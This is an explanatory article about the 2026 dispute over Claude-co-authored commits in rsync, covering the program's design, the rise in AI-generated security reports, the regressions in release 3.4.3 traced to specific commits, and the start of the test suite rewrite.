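# The dispute over AI-written code in rsync

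## rsync, its maintainer and the rise in security reports

rsync is a free, open-source program that copies files from one place to another, on a single computer or across a network, and keeps the two copies in step. System administrators have used it since 1996, mostly for backups and for mirroring software archives. In late May 2026 it became the subject of a public quarrel. Release 3.4.3, which the project had put out on 20 May to close security holes, broke some users' backups, and people who went looking for the reason found that many recent changes to the program named Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, as a co-author.

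Programmers on a project like rsync store each change to the source code as a *commit*, which contains the altered lines, an author and a short description. The description can include a *co-author line*, which names a second author. In *Go Hug an Open Source Maintainer (and is Rsync Slop Now?)*, the software engineer Gareth Dwyer counted about 130 commits to rsync in the twelve months up to the dispute. Andrew Tridgell, the program's original author, made 110 of them, many with the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude". The line shows that Claude had some part in a commit, but not how large that part was or how closely Tridgell read the result before accepting it.

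### What rsync does

rsync is designed to avoid sending data that the receiving computer already has. It first compares each file's size and modification time, and skips the file if both match. *Open-source file sync tool rsync 3.5.2 fixes a CPU exhaustion flaw* (Pogorelec, 2026) briefly describes how it handles a file that has changed. The receiver divides its old copy into blocks and calculates two checksums for each one (a checksum is a short number computed from a piece of data, so that identical pieces always give the same number). One checksum is quick to compute, and the other is slower but much more reliable. The receiver sends both to the sender, which slides a window along the new version of the file, looking for stretches whose quick checksum matches, and confirms each match with the reliable one. The receiver takes confirmed blocks from its old copy, so the sender doesn't have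 to send them. If somebody adds a paragraph at the top of a long document, rsync sends little more than that paragraph.

This makes rsync useful to anyone who moves large collections of files that change a little at a time. Gentoo, a version of Linux, fetches its whole tree of installable packages with rsync, according to its security notice, Gentoo's *rsync* (2026). Many machines also run rsync as a *daemon*, a server that waits in the background and offers certain directories, called modules, to clients that connect. Anyone can fetch files from a public module without an account. *Sequoia's New rsync* (2025) reproduces a January 2025 report by the journalist Bill Toulas, which put the number of rsync servers exposed to the internet at over 660,000. That figure excludes private backup scripts on machines that outsiders can't reach, which may well be the more common use.

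It was backups that set off the quarrel, and one kind in particular. Suppose an office server copies the files on a laptop every night, into a folder named after the date. On 18 May it makes a full copy of 50,000 files in a folder called 2026-05-18. By the next night 40 of the files have changed. The server now runs this command:

`rsync -a --link-dest=/backups/2026-05-18 laptop:/home/ana/ /backups/2026-05-19/`

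The option `--link-dest` makes the folder of 18 May an *alternative basis directory*, an earlier copy that rsync compares the laptop's files against. For each of the 49,960 unchanged files, rsync creates a hard link in the new folder, which is a second name for data already on the disk and takes up almost no space. It fetches the other 40 from the laptop and can use their old versions as the basis for the block comparison. The folder of 19 May then works as a complete backup but takes up little more space than those 40 files. The owner can delete the folder of 18 May without harming the new backup, because the data stays on the disk as long as any name points to it.

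Two related options treat unchanged files differently. `--copy-dest` makes real copies of them from the earlier folder, while `--compare-dest` leaves them out, so the new folder holds only the files that changed.

People put commands like this into scripts scheduled to run at night, and then forget about them. If a new release of rsync handles the basis directory differently, a script that has worked for ten years may stop, or may copy all 50,000 files again, and people may not notice for weeks. Programmers call this a *regression*, a fault in which something that worked in an earlier release fails in a later one. Most users regard rsync as finished, so a regression is worse for them than a missing feature.

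### The maintainers and the releases

Tridgell is an Australian programmer also known for Samba, which lets Unix and Linux machines share files with Windows. He wrote rsync with Paul Mackerras and published it in June 1996. Around 2002 he handed it to Wayne Davison, who maintained it for more than twenty years. In *Rsync 3.3.0 released* (April 2024), Davison explained that "various life events have been monopolizing my time" and that Tridgell had agreed to come back, along with Mackerras. The new team would work more on maintenance than on new features.

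Tridgell did most of that maintenance, by Dwyer's count of commits. He is retired and works on rsync unpaid. OSnews, a technology site openly hostile to AI-written code, quotes him as saying he would "rather be out sailing than working on rsync security issues". According to the same article, he maintains around 65,000 lines of code.

Security issues have nevertheless taken up most of his time on the project. A *CVE* is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Having a number doesn't guarantee that a flaw is serious, or even that the developers agree it is a flaw. When the rsync project (2026) announced release 3.4.2, it complained that one CVE against it was "inflated" and that whoever obtained it had never contacted the developers.

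Someone who finds a security flaw usually reports it to the developers in private. The developers then prepare a fix under *embargo*, keeping it secret until its release so that attackers do not learn of the flaw before users can update. Distributors, who package the program for each version of Linux, may get the fix a little early. Tridgell mentions sending them patches for older versions the week before the 3.5.0 release (Tridgell, 2026, *rsync 3.5.0 released with fixes for 33 CVEs*). He released 3.4.4 without an embargo because it involved no new security issues and only repaired what 3.4.3 had broken (Tridgell, 2026, *rsync 3.4.4 released, regression fixes*).

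Developers who must keep a security fix secret until its release cannot ask the public to try it on unusual machines and old scripts. They have to rely on their own trials and on the *test suite*, the programs a project runs to check that its software still behaves as intended. On its website, the rsync project attributes the trouble with 3.4.3 to tests that covered too little and to the fact that a security release cannot be widely tested beforehand.

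The table below lists the releases that matter for the dispute. The dates for releases up to 3.4.4 come from the project's website, and the later dates come from Tridgell's announcement, Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.5.1 Fixes Path Regressions, Adds Protocol 33* (2026) and Pogorelec.

| Release | Date | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4.0 | 14 January 2025 | Security fixes (six CVEs) |
| 3.4.1 | 15 January 2025 | Repair of regressions in 3.4.0 |
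| 3.4.2 | 28 April 2026 | General release with eight security-related items, one of them with a CVE |
| 3.4.3 | 20 May 2026 | Security fixes (six CVEs) |
| 3.4.4 | 8 June 2026 | Repair of regressions in 3.4.3 |
| 3.5.0 | 12 August 2026 | Security fixes (33 CVEs) |
| 3.5.1 | September 2026 | Repair of regressions in 3.5.0, some additions |
| 3.5.2 | 4 November 2026 | One security fix, new controls over processor and disk priority |

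All three large security releases needed a repair release afterwards. The first pair, 3.4.0 and 3.4.1, dates from January 2025. The critics of May 2026 were counting commits made since 3.4.1, so the problems in 3.4.0 came before any of the commits they objected to. One earlier case is weak evidence, but it shows that an rsync security release could break things for users without those commits.

Releases also became more frequent. Six came out between 28 April and 4 November 2026, a little over six months. The previous six, from 3.2.5 to 3.4.1, had taken 29 months.

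### The rise in security reports

Tridgell says the pace changed because security reports had begun to flood in, many of them AI-generated, though some came from people who had done careful analysis by hand. The same thing happened to other projects in those months, and several of their maintainers have given figures.

The steepest well-known rise is on the private security list of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer whose comment Willison (2026) reproduced, recalled that the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. During 2025 that rose to perhaps ten a week, and Tarreau attributed the whole increase to "AI slop", meaning plausible-looking but baseless reports. From the beginning of 2026 the list received five to ten reports *a day*, most of them correct, and the kernel team had to bring in more maintainers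 to cope. The team also began to see the same bug reported by two people using different tools, which had never happened before and now happened daily. These are Tarreau's round figures from memory, but the rise is more than tenfold, so it would still be large if they were somewhat off.

curl, a program for transferring data that sits inside a vast number of devices and applications, shows a smaller increase of the same kind. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in late May 2026, in a post that Willison (2026) quoted, that reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times the rate of 2024. That came to more than one a day. Stenberg was working longer hours than ever before, to the point where his wife had raised it with him.

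A maintainer of rclone, a tool similar to rsync but for cloud storage, said the project had received about 20 security disclosures in its first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month of 2026. GitHub, which hosts both projects' code, was also taking three to four weeks to assign a CVE number instead of two or three days, so rclone's releases went out with "CVE-PENDING" in place of the number.

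These figures all count reports, which take little effort to send. Fixes are stronger evidence, because a developer has to accept that something is wrong before changing the code. A developer on Go, the programming language that began at Google, published the number of security issues fixed in each of its monthly releases since January 2024. The totals were 14 in 2024, 25 in 2025 and 37 in 2026 by 2 June. The monthly figures vary widely (ten in October 2025, none in November, eleven in May 2026, three in June), but the rise is too large to be explained by that variation. Reports to Go rose even faster. About 16 percent of all the reports the project received from January 2020 to early April 2026 came in the last 30 days of that period, roughly twelve times the average monthly rate.

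The number of valid reports depends on whether "valid" includes real defects that have no bearing on security. This distinction seems to explain why Tarreau called most of the kernel reports correct but also proposed, in May, new guidance for people who send them. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, observed that people using automated tools were filing more and more security reports, most of which should have been treated as ordinary bugs. The rclone maintainer found something worth looking at in about 75 percent of cases, though the configurations needed to trigger the problems were increasingly unlikely.

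curl's figures separate the two meanings. In April 2026 Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the share of reports that turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities at 15 to 16 percent. Another 43 percent or so were "just a bug", by the average that Stenberg (2026) gave in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. That leaves about four reports in ten that were neither. It sounds like a poor yield, but 15 percent is slightly better than curl managed in 2024, before the AI reports arrived, and it now applies to four or five times as many reports. The number of real flaws must have grown about as fast as the pile. In October curl prepared a release with fixes for 22 vulnerabilities at once, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

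So a maintainer can't ignore the reports, but can't simply act on them either. Of 45 findings from one scanner that Stenberg describes, five were real vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs. One recommended a change that would have created the weakness it warned about. Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that sorting such reports is now the bottleneck. Valsorda, who used to lead Go's security team, taught its new members that a private report was a favour to the project and deserved a prompt answer. That made sense while finding flaws took rare skill, but now maintainers and attackers can run the same AI models as the people who send the reports.

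If that is right, embargoes lose much of their purpose too, because other people's models can probably find any flaw that one person's model has found. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, drew that conclusion for the kernel. In a message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*, he wrote that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret" and that handling them on a private list wastes everybody's time. Valsorda admits that his argument describes 2026 and may not last. A small project also has a clear reason to keep using embargoes, since a fix published before the distributors have packaged it leaves most users exposed in the meantime. rsync kept using them and accepted that fixes prepared under embargo get little testing.

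The developer who published Go's figures thought the rise in security reports was enough to explain rsync's troubles, because more reports lead to more fixes, which change more code and introduce more bugs. This had happened to Go on a small scale. It released ten security fixes on 7 October 2025 and had to put out another release six days later because one of them had broken something. The argument would hold whoever wrote the fixes. But Tridgell had also responded to the reports by taking up several AI tools, so the extra work and the co-author lines arrived in rsync at about the same time. A rise in regressions after that could be due to either, and finding out which requires tracing each fault in 3.4.3 to the commit that caused it.

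## The faults in release 3.4.3 and where they came from

Tridgell released 3.4.3 to fix six security holes, and most of the faults that followed came from the way he fixed two of them. *rsync 3.4.3 released* (Tridgell, 2026) describes all six. The severity scores below run from 0 to 10. The score for CVE-2026-29518 uses a newer edition of the scoring system than the others, so it isn't strictly comparable.

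| CVE | Score | Who was exposed | The flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-29518 | 7.3 | Daemons running without chroot | A local attacker could redirect the daemon's reads and writes with a symlink race |
| CVE-2026-43619 | 6.3 | Daemons running without chroot | The same race on renaming, deleting and similar operations |
| CVE-2026-43617 | 4.8 | Daemons with the setting "daemon chroot" | Bans on clients by hostname could fail to take effect |
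| CVE-2026-43618 | 8.1 | Daemons that accept compressed transfers | A logged-in client could read parts of the daemon's memory, passwords included |
| CVE-2026-43620 | 6.5 | Anyone fetching files from a malicious server | The server could crash the client |
| CVE-2026-45232 | 3.1 | Clients that connect through a web proxy | A hostile proxy could overwrite one byte of memory |

CVE-2026-43620 remained after an incomplete earlier fix. Tridgell had added a check to the function that sends files, but not to a nearly identical block in the function that receives them. A server could therefore attack ordinary clients, which is a wider exposure than the original flaw, where a client attacked a daemon.

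### Chroot and the symlink race

*chroot* is a Unix operation that changes which directory a running program treats as the top of the file system. Suppose a daemon offers a module called backups, stored in /srv/backups. If the daemon calls chroot on that directory before serving a client, the path /etc/passwd then means /srv/backups/etc/passwd, and no path or link can lead the program outside the directory. Only a program with administrator rights can call chroot. According to rsync's changelog, the daemon now uses chroot when it works and otherwise cleans up the paths itself, so a daemon started by an ordinary user runs without chroot even if nobody chose that. Administrators can also turn chroot off with the setting "use chroot = no".

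Without chroot, the daemon has to check for itself that it stays inside the module. Suppose a client sends a file to photos/passwd. The daemon checks that photos is a real directory inside the module, then opens the file. Between the two steps, someone with write access to the module replaces photos with a symbolic link (a *symlink*, a small file that points to another path) to /etc. If the daemon has administrator rights, it then overwrites the system's /etc/passwd. This attack is called a *symlink race*.

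The swap can come after even the most careful check, so the usual defence is to have the kernel check the path and open it in one operation. The program opens a starting directory, gives the kernel a path relative to it, and tells the kernel to fail if the lookup leaves that directory. Linux has offered this since version 5.6 through the openat2 call's RESOLVE_BENEATH option, and FreeBSD 13 and macOS 15 have an equivalent. On other systems, a program can walk the path one directory at a time and refuse every symlink, which is safe but also blocks harmless symlinks.

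rsync's function for this is called secure_relative_open(), the *secure open* for short. Tridgell wrote it for release 3.4.0, after researchers at Google reported that a malicious server could read a client's files. A patch from that work, as openSUSE packages it, makes the receiving side open its earlier copy of a file through the secure open instead of with a plain open. The next patch in the series, Tridgell (2024), in *disallow ../ elements in relpath for secure_relative_open*, added a rule that the path passed to it must not contain "..", the Unix notation for "one directory up". The patch dates from 26 November 2024 and has no co-author line. The rule that later broke people's backups therefore began before the commits that the critics of 2026 objected to, in a narrower form.

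That first version walked the path and refused every symlink, even harmless ones. This broke the option -K, which tells rsync to treat a symlink to a directory as a directory. Users reported the problem on the project's GitHub page as issue #715. On 30 April 2026, according to the date on the Yocto Project's copy of the commit, Tridgell switched the secure open to openat2 on Linux, which allows symlinks that stay inside the starting directory. The commit message, which Debian reproduces, lists Claude Opus 4.7 as co-author. It also records a manual check that the new code blocked four ways of escaping, and a full run of the test suite in which all 47 tests passed. The commit fixed a regression that commits from 2024 had caused, but it also introduced a new one, which people found when they tried to build 3.4.3 on older systems.

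For 3.4.3 Tridgell extended the secure open to daemons without chroot. He then found the same weakness in eleven other operations that take a path, including renaming, deleting and creating directories, and added a guarded version of each. An audit with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, found three more unguarded places, according to a commit that SUSE distributes. In one of them an attacker could point a --copy-dest directory at a symlink and read files outside the module. These fixes went into rsync through a single pull request, #895, listed in rsync's *Releases* as "combined security fixes for 3.4.3 release". (A *pull request* is a proposed set of commits that others can comment on before a maintainer accepts it.) The next item opened on rsync's GitHub page, #896, was a complaint that rsync no longer compiled.

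### How the fix broke --link-dest

Issue #915 did the most damage to backups. It concerns daemons without chroot and people who name the earlier backup relative to the new one, for instance:

`rsync -a --link-dest=../monday /home/ana/ server::backups/tuesday/`

The double colon tells rsync to talk to a daemon, and backups is the module. In 3.4.3 the command went wrong as follows.

1. The daemon moves into the destination, /srv/backups/tuesday.
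2. For each file the client offers, say report.odt, it looks for an earlier copy at ../monday/report.odt. That is /srv/backups/monday/report.odt, which is still inside the module.
3. Release 3.4.1 asked the kernel for that path directly, found the file and made a hard link. Release 3.4.3 uses the guarded operations, which treat the current directory as the boundary. Because the path begins with "..", rsync rejects it as invalid without looking any further.
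4. The daemon concludes that there is no earlier copy and fetches the whole file.

The same thing happens to every other file. If 40 of the laptop's 50,000 files have changed, the daemon still fetches all 50,000 and stores them as new data. It reports no error, and the backup is complete and correct, but each night's backup takes up as much space as a full copy, until the disk is full.

*Fix --link-dest=../sibling regression from symlink-race hardening (#915)*, a pull request of 30 May by seanedwards (2026), who had never worked on rsync, gave a fuller account of the fault and proposed a repair written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The first attempt covered only the case in the issue. seanedwards thought coding agents commonly fix a problem as reported without looking at what surrounds it, and kept probing. A later pass showed that the fault was wider. The operations for linking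 and renaming checked whether they were running in a daemon without chroot, and applied their guards only if they were. The code that opens an earlier copy to rebuild a *changed* file had no such check. So transferring a changed file with an earlier copy at ../monday could also fail in daemons that used chroot, and even when copying locally if the user had turned on block comparison.

seanedwards saw those transfers stop with the message "got a block match with no basis file". Tridgell had added that message on 24 May, four days after the release, so users of 3.4.3 itself would not have seen it. From the way the code worked before that date, they should have got a false report that the file had failed verification instead.

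Tridgell thanked seanedwards but merged his own repair on 3 June. *receiver* (Tridgell, 2026), a set of commits that AlmaLinux has adapted for an older version of rsync, includes it. The repair moves the boundary from the current directory to the top of the module. rsync puts the name of the current directory in front of the path, which gives tuesday/../monday/report.odt, and has the kernel look that up without leaving /srv/backups. The kernel goes down into tuesday, back up to /srv/backups and down into monday, and never leaves the module. The kernel rejects a path such as ../../elsewhere because it would leave the module. The changelog for 3.4.4 describes this in one sentence that makes the change of boundary look like part of the fault, although in the code it is part of the repair. Transfers that have no module boundary, or that use chroot to enforce it, go back to a plain open.

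The repair works only where the kernel supports confined lookup. On other systems, rsync still refuses every path with "..", and relative basis directories still fail in daemons without chroot. rsync's changelog lists Solaris, OpenBSD, NetBSD, Cygwin (a Unix layer for Windows) and Linux before 5.6 as affected. FreeBSD before 13 and macOS before 15 should be affected too. Users of those systems can give an absolute path, which works everywhere.

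Tridgell described the broken uses as "valid (but unusual)" in a post quoted in *'Please do not vibe f--- up this software'* (Page, 2026), but seanedwards called a sibling directory the standard layout for rotating backups. Both can be right, since the layout is common but a daemon without chroot is less common. The combination is not new. Rubson (2016), in *--fuzzy --fuzzy does not work with daemon*, reported a different bug with a command that used `--link-dest="../2016-12-28/"` against a daemon. In a later comment, the same user, signing as Ben, narrowed that bug to daemons with chroot off and said they had since turned chroot on for the modules used in production.

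This history is evidence against the defence that the security fix in 3.4.3 merely exposed a coding error from 2007. In a fix from the 2000s, rsync's developers deliberately allowed a safe number of ".." steps in these options for daemons without chroot. The repair changes where the secure open sets its boundary and when the receiver uses it, both of which come from the security work of 2024 and 2026, whereas fixing an old error would have meant correcting old code.

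It is harder to say whether #915 explains the complaint that drew the most attention, from a Mastodon user whose --compare-dest backups had stopped working. The option fits, since the changelog lists --compare-dest, --link-dest and --copy-dest among the options that 3.4.4 repaired. But the silent form of #915 occurs only with a daemon without chroot and a path with "..", and it turns an incremental backup into a full one without any error. Page describes a user whose system "failed" on anything other than a full backup. That sounds more like a transfer that stops, which could happen with changed files in the wider form of the fault, or like a different fault. The complaint probably comes from the same family of faults, but no evidence links it to #915 in particular.

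### The other faults and the commits behind them

During the dispute, a Hacker News commenter, Tiberium, listed five "(likely) bad commits" and the issues each had apparently caused. The table compares that list with the repairs in 3.4.4 and adds the memory change in 3.4.2. "Unconfirmed" in the last column means that it is not yet known whether Claude is named on that commit.

| Issue | What went wrong | Repair in 3.4.4 | Suspected commit | Names Claude |
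|---|---|---|---|---|
| #900, #905 | rsync did not compile on Linux systems with older header files | Use openat2 only if the system's headers include it | 4fa7156 | Yes (Opus 4.7) |
| #904 | The same | The same | Not on the list | Unconfirmed |
| #924 | The same | The same | 1d5b5ab | Unconfirmed |
| #896 | rsync did not compile on systems without two newer calls for creating special files | Fall back to the older call | 30656c5 | Unconfirmed |
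| #915 | Relative basis directories did not work in daemons without chroot | Draw the boundary at the top of the module | 30656c5 | Unconfirmed |
| #897 | A daemon serving the whole file system, "/", could not send any file | Remove the leading slash before the secure open | 859d44f | Unconfirmed |
| #910 | The receiver rejected entries for files that were missing at the sender | Accept those entries | 8112445 | Unconfirmed |
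| #959 | rsync wiped all newly allocated memory | Undo the change | d046525 | Yes (Opus 4.6) |

The failed builds have the clearest cause. A compiler reads *header files*, which list the calls that the system offers. The header for openat2 is missing on older Linux systems, but the commit of 30 April required it there too. The reason given in the commit message was that a build without the header should fail with a clear "no such file" error "rather than silently disabling the protection". According to the message, the only case that mattered was a system with the header but an old kernel, which the code handled at run time.

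So this was a deliberate choice, and Tridgell accepted the argument for it. But more people compile rsync on older systems than expected. A failed build at least doesn't harm anyone's files, because the old version of rsync stays in place. Tiberium names a different commit for #924, but the same repair fixed it, so the cause was at least of the same kind.

Commit 30656c5 holds up as the source of #896 and #915. It introduced the guarded versions of the path operations, including the one for special files that older systems couldn't compile, and it extended the ban on "..". The 2024 rule applied only to the file's path, but by 3.4.3 the ban also covered the basis directory where rsync looks for that file, such as ../monday.

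The fault in #897 is a smaller version of the same problem. When a module's path is "/", the file's path inside the module begins with a slash, and the secure open rejects any path that begins with one. A daemon serving such a module without chroot could not send any files and reported "Invalid argument" for each one. The fix takes nine lines. The fault is consistent with Tiberium's suspicion, because it was absent from 3.4.2, and 3.4.3 first put the sending side's reads through the secure open.

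Issue #910 comes from a different part of the work. When a file named in the command no longer exists, rsync can send the receiver an entry whose file type and permissions are all zero, so that the receiver may delete its copy. Tridgell tightened several checks on incoming data in 3.4.3, and they rejected this unusual but legitimate entry. Tiberium blames the same commit for #927, which 3.4.4 did not fix. The list was largely well founded. Each repair was to the kind of code it had identified, though for some issues the particular commit is still only suspected.

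The changelog for 3.4.4 credits fifteen reports, some of which concern older faults. Issues #724, #725, #829 and #880 were filed before #895, the pull request that brought in the security fixes, so they describe problems that 3.4.3 did not cause. In the first two, a user had told rsync to keep partial files from interrupted transfers in a directory given by an absolute path. A resumed transfer could then fail verification on every attempt, although the data was correct. The secure open rejected the absolute path, so rsync left the matching blocks out of its checksum and the checksums differed. This fault dates from the work of 2024. Another report, #959, concerns 3.4.2. Of the remaining ten, five are failed builds.

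Tridgell's repair for the interrupted transfers, dated 24 May and naming Claude Opus 4.7, contained a fault. It added a check that makes rsync stop with an error if the sender refers to a block of the old file and the receiver has not opened that file. But a receiver sometimes discards incoming data on purpose, for example when it can't write to the destination directory. It then has no old file open and no file name, so rsync crashed when the new check tried to print the name. A contributor named pterror explained this in a commit of 5 June and made the check apply only when the receiver is writing a file. AlmaLinux also carries that commit.

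Of all the faults here, this one has the best-documented link to a commit that names Claude. The crash could not have happened without the new code, and an ordinary transfer could trigger it with neither machine malicious. No official release contained the fault, because it arose after 3.4.3 and pterror fixed it three days before 3.4.4.

### The memory change

On 22 April 2026, a week before release 3.4.2, Tridgell changed how rsync obtains memory. In C, the standard function `malloc` returns a block of memory that may still contain data the program previously kept there, while `calloc` returns a block in which every byte is zero. rsync had used `malloc` for most purposes and `calloc` where the code specifically requested zeroed memory. After the change, it used `calloc` for every new block and also zeroed the added part when it enlarged a list.

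*zero all new memory from allocations* (Tridgell, 2026), a commit whose message names Claude Opus 4.6, gives its purpose as "more predictable behaviour" if a bug makes rsync read memory that it has not filled in. That is a reasonable precaution for a program under security review, because leftover memory can contain passwords. One of the six flaws fixed in 3.4.0 leaked uninitialised memory to an attacker, but that memory was on the stack, where functions keep their temporary values, and `calloc` has no effect there.

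GodelNumbering, another Hacker News commenter, quoted the altered lines as "a good example of what slips through LLM attention". The commenter argued that the change treats `calloc` as a strict improvement even though it adds overhead, which becomes significant for large and repeated allocations.

The extra time `calloc` takes depends on where the memory comes from. A good `calloc` can skip wiping memory fresh from the operating system, which is already zero, but it has to wipe memory the program has used before. O'Dell (2016), in *Patch*, a message to the developers of the web cache Varnish, estimated that on modern systems the extra time matters only when a program allocates and frees an object over and over in a tight loop, or when the object is large. For small objects, O'Dell put it at very little to zero. Even for large objects the time is modest, since a current processor can wipe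 a gigabyte in about a tenth of a second.

The effect on memory use can be worse. Operating systems generally don't set aside physical memory for a block until the program writes to it, so a large, mostly empty table uses little physical memory. If `calloc` has to write zeros to the whole table, all of it takes up physical memory. rsync keeps lists that grow with the number of files, so this effect would be most likely to appear on a server with millions of files.

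Nobody in that exchange measured the change's effect on speed or memory. GodelNumbering gave no timings, and the changelog for 3.4.4 records the revert and the issue number, #959, but no figures for time or memory. The revert shows that Tridgell came to think the change was not worth keeping, but not that it made backups noticeably slower. In the same release he made rsync always clear the structure that holds a file's details, which protects a known weak spot without clearing every allocation.

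The change was only a few lines long, and any C programmer could have made it by hand for the same reason. GodelNumbering's charge of inattention is plausible but hard to test, because a programmer who had considered the drawback and accepted it would have written the same lines.

### An expert reads the new code

The best-informed criticism came from Aleksa Sarai, who designed openat2 for Linux. On 1 June, Sarai opened pull request #939 under the name cyphar, with four commits and three complaints (cyphar, 2026, in *linux*).

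The most practical one concerned an error code called EAGAIN. When a confined lookup passes through "..", the kernel must check that nobody has moved a directory in the meantime. If anyone renames a file or mounts a disk anywhere on the machine at that moment, the lookup fails with EAGAIN, meaning "try again". The code from the commit of 30 April did not retry. cyphar warned that this causes occasional unexplained failures on even a modestly busy machine. Other programs that use the call retry it, and about 256 attempts had been enough even on machines with a great many renames.

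cyphar thought this might account for some of the instability that users reported, but nobody had posted the traces that would settle it. In 3.4.3 it can't have happened often, because rsync turned away paths with ".." before they reached the kernel, so the trouble could arise only by way of a symlink that itself contained "..". The repair for #915 sends paths such as tuesday/../monday to the kernel as a matter of course, which makes a retry more important.

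Another complaint was about a fallback for Linux that used the equivalent option from FreeBSD and macOS. Linux's older open call ignores options it doesn't recognise, so the fallback would have opened files without confinement while appearing to work. This would happen only in a very strange build environment, and cyphar didn't consider it exploitable.

The third complaint concerned the cause of #915, the ban on "..". A long comment in the code justified the ban by saying that the kernel's confinement blocks only some attempts to escape through "..". cyphar, who had written the feature for Linux, called this "categorically false" because the kernel blocks every such attempt, wherever the ".." appears in the path. The real motive appeared to be consistency with the older method, which can't handle ".." safely. But the two methods could never behave alike, because the kernel's method permits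 symlinks, which may contain "..". cyphar proposed allowing ".." wherever the kernel can confine it, and pointed out that there are safe ways to handle it even without such a kernel, one of which Go already uses.

Tridgell welcomed the help and also wrote to cyphar privately. He found that the change failed on FreeBSD and macOS, where the error codes differ. On 6 June he reported that he had merged some basic fixes for openat2 and asked whether anything in the pull request was still needed. He also posted a review that began "codex and claude flag errno handling issues in this". C programs read the reason a call failed from a shared variable called errno. cyphar's code closed a file before reading errno, which can overwrite it, so the new retry loop might retry or stop when it shouldn't. This looks like a real bug, found by AI tools in an expert's correction of code that an AI had helped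 to write. The pull request stayed open after that exchange.

A Hacker News commenter with a background in the same kind of programming, amluto, criticised a handful of examples from commit 30656c5. Some objections were about readability. By convention, a function whose name ends in "at" takes a starting directory as an extra argument, but the ones amluto cited did not, and one had the repetitive name do_utimensat_at. amluto also wanted a plain statement of what the secure open guaranteed to the functions that used it, and had found only part of one, in a comment halfway through the code. Other objections were about security. If a guarded function received no path, or a path that began with a slash, it called the old, unguarded version.

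That last point turned out to describe a vulnerability. Release 3.5.0 fixed it as CVE-2026-53795, which the changelog rates high and credits to a researcher, Omar Elsayed. The functions for renaming and linking dropped their protection whenever one of the two paths was absolute, which let an attacker place files outside the destination. amluto had described the pattern about two months before the fix. The commit had left a gap in a new defence rather than opening a new hole, since these operations had no such protection before 3.4.3.

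cyphar joined that discussion and was kinder to Tridgell than to the code. Claude often writes like this, cyphar observed, and its bad assumptions are very hard to notice unless the reader treats the code as the work of a stranger. Somebody who has just spent an hour talking the problem through with the model finds that difficult. For this reason cyphar mostly uses such models to review code and write tests. Writing the code oneself forces one to think about the unusual cases, and a reviewer who has skipped that step doesn't know what to look for.

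### What a co-author line can show

Many people in the dispute traced a fault to a commit, saw that the commit named Claude, and looked no further. Claude's name on a faulty commit is weak evidence that its help caused the fault when nearly all the recent commits name Claude. Suppose nine in ten of them do, and Claude's help makes no difference to the number of faults. The chance that five faulty commits all name Claude is still 0.9^5, or about 59 percent.

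A fair test would compare them with commits of the same kind, from the same months, that a person wrote alone, but rsync has hardly any. The next best comparison is earlier security work on the same part of the program, which also broke things. In August 2022, before Anthropic had released Claude, Wayne Davison, then rsync's maintainer, fixed a flaw that let a malicious server write files the client had not asked for. In Arch Linux's *[rsync] Latest CVE-2022-29154 patch seems to cause other bugs* (2022), one user described five nightly backups that had run for years and now hung for hours with the processor at full load. Red Hat's *RSYNC package update breaks usage of relative paths in --files-from option* records that the same fix also stopped rsync from copying files that a user had listed with paths such as ../testdir/file8.txt. The January 2025 release then broke symlinked directories.

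rsync's maintainers have tightened its handling of paths three times since 2022, and each time they broke legitimate paths, twice ones containing "..". This seems to be a hazard of the work, because rsync accepts many kinds of paths and a rule strict enough to block an attacker tends to block some legitimate backups too. Three cases are too few to show whether Claude made the third one worse, and the third change was also by far the largest, affecting eleven operations at once.

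A fault's content can be better evidence of its origin than the name attached to it. The false statement about RESOLVE_BENEATH is the best evidence against Claude in this release. It is made confidently and in detail, in a code comment that uses it to justify extending the ban that broke #915. cyphar thought the model had assumed it was true. But Tridgell had banned ".." from file paths in 2024, and Claude may have been extending his rule or following an instruction. cyphar also allowed for something like this, and said it was hard to know without the chat logs. Either way, Tridgell accepted the comment, and most programmers would have done the same, because few people know the kernel's rules on this point as well as the person who wrote them.

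A missing co-author line is no better as a guide. Tridgell's repair for #915 doesn't name Claude, so anyone sorting rsync's commits by their co-author lines would count it as the work of a person alone. The repair is, as he said, "a bit different" from the one seanedwards had written with Claude Code, but it draws the same new boundary by the same method. The commit message refers readers to seanedwards's pull request and describes the current directory as "a guaranteed lexical prefix" of the module's path, an unusual phrase that also appears in seanedwards's message.

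## The test suite rewritten with Claude

Many of the commits that name Claude did not touch rsync itself. They changed its test suite, which Tridgell replaced in the days after 3.4.3 came out. Until then each test was a shell script, a file of commands like those a person types into a terminal. Dwyer counted 45 such files, and one pull request, #903, put 95 Python programs in their place and deleted the originals. (The count may be slightly off, since the full run of 30 April that Debian reproduces already had 47 tests.)

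A typical test creates a few files, runs rsync on them and checks the result. The test programs are not part of the rsync that people install, so a bad test can't damage a backup directly. It can only miss a fault that a better test would have caught. Many commenters still blamed the rewrite for the broken backups. The rewrite also made the recent changes to rsync look very large. OSnews reported 16,000 lines added and 6,000 removed within a few weeks, in a project of 65,000 lines, and much of that change was in the tests.

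Some of Tridgell's defenders went further and said that Claude's recent work was nearly all on tests and automatic builds. mort96, a Hacker News commenter, called this misleading because nearly all recent commits were about tests and builds, whoever wrote them, and many of the others also named Claude from 29 April onwards. mort96 was right to separate test and build commits from the rest, because the faults in 3.4.3 came from changes to the program.

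### What changed, and when

The rewrite is easy to confuse with an earlier change to the *test runner*, the program that starts each test and collects the results. Release 3.4.2, of 28 April, replaced the old runner, a shell script, with a Python program called runtests.py. According to rsync's changelog, the new runner can run several tests at once, which makes the suite about seven times faster on typical hardware, and it works better with Valgrind, a tool that finds memory errors. The tests themselves remained shell scripts. The Yocto Project, which packages software for embedded Linux systems, had to adapt its rsync package to the new runner. On 2 June, its package was still collecting the shell tests, whose names end in ".test", and passing them to runtests.py.

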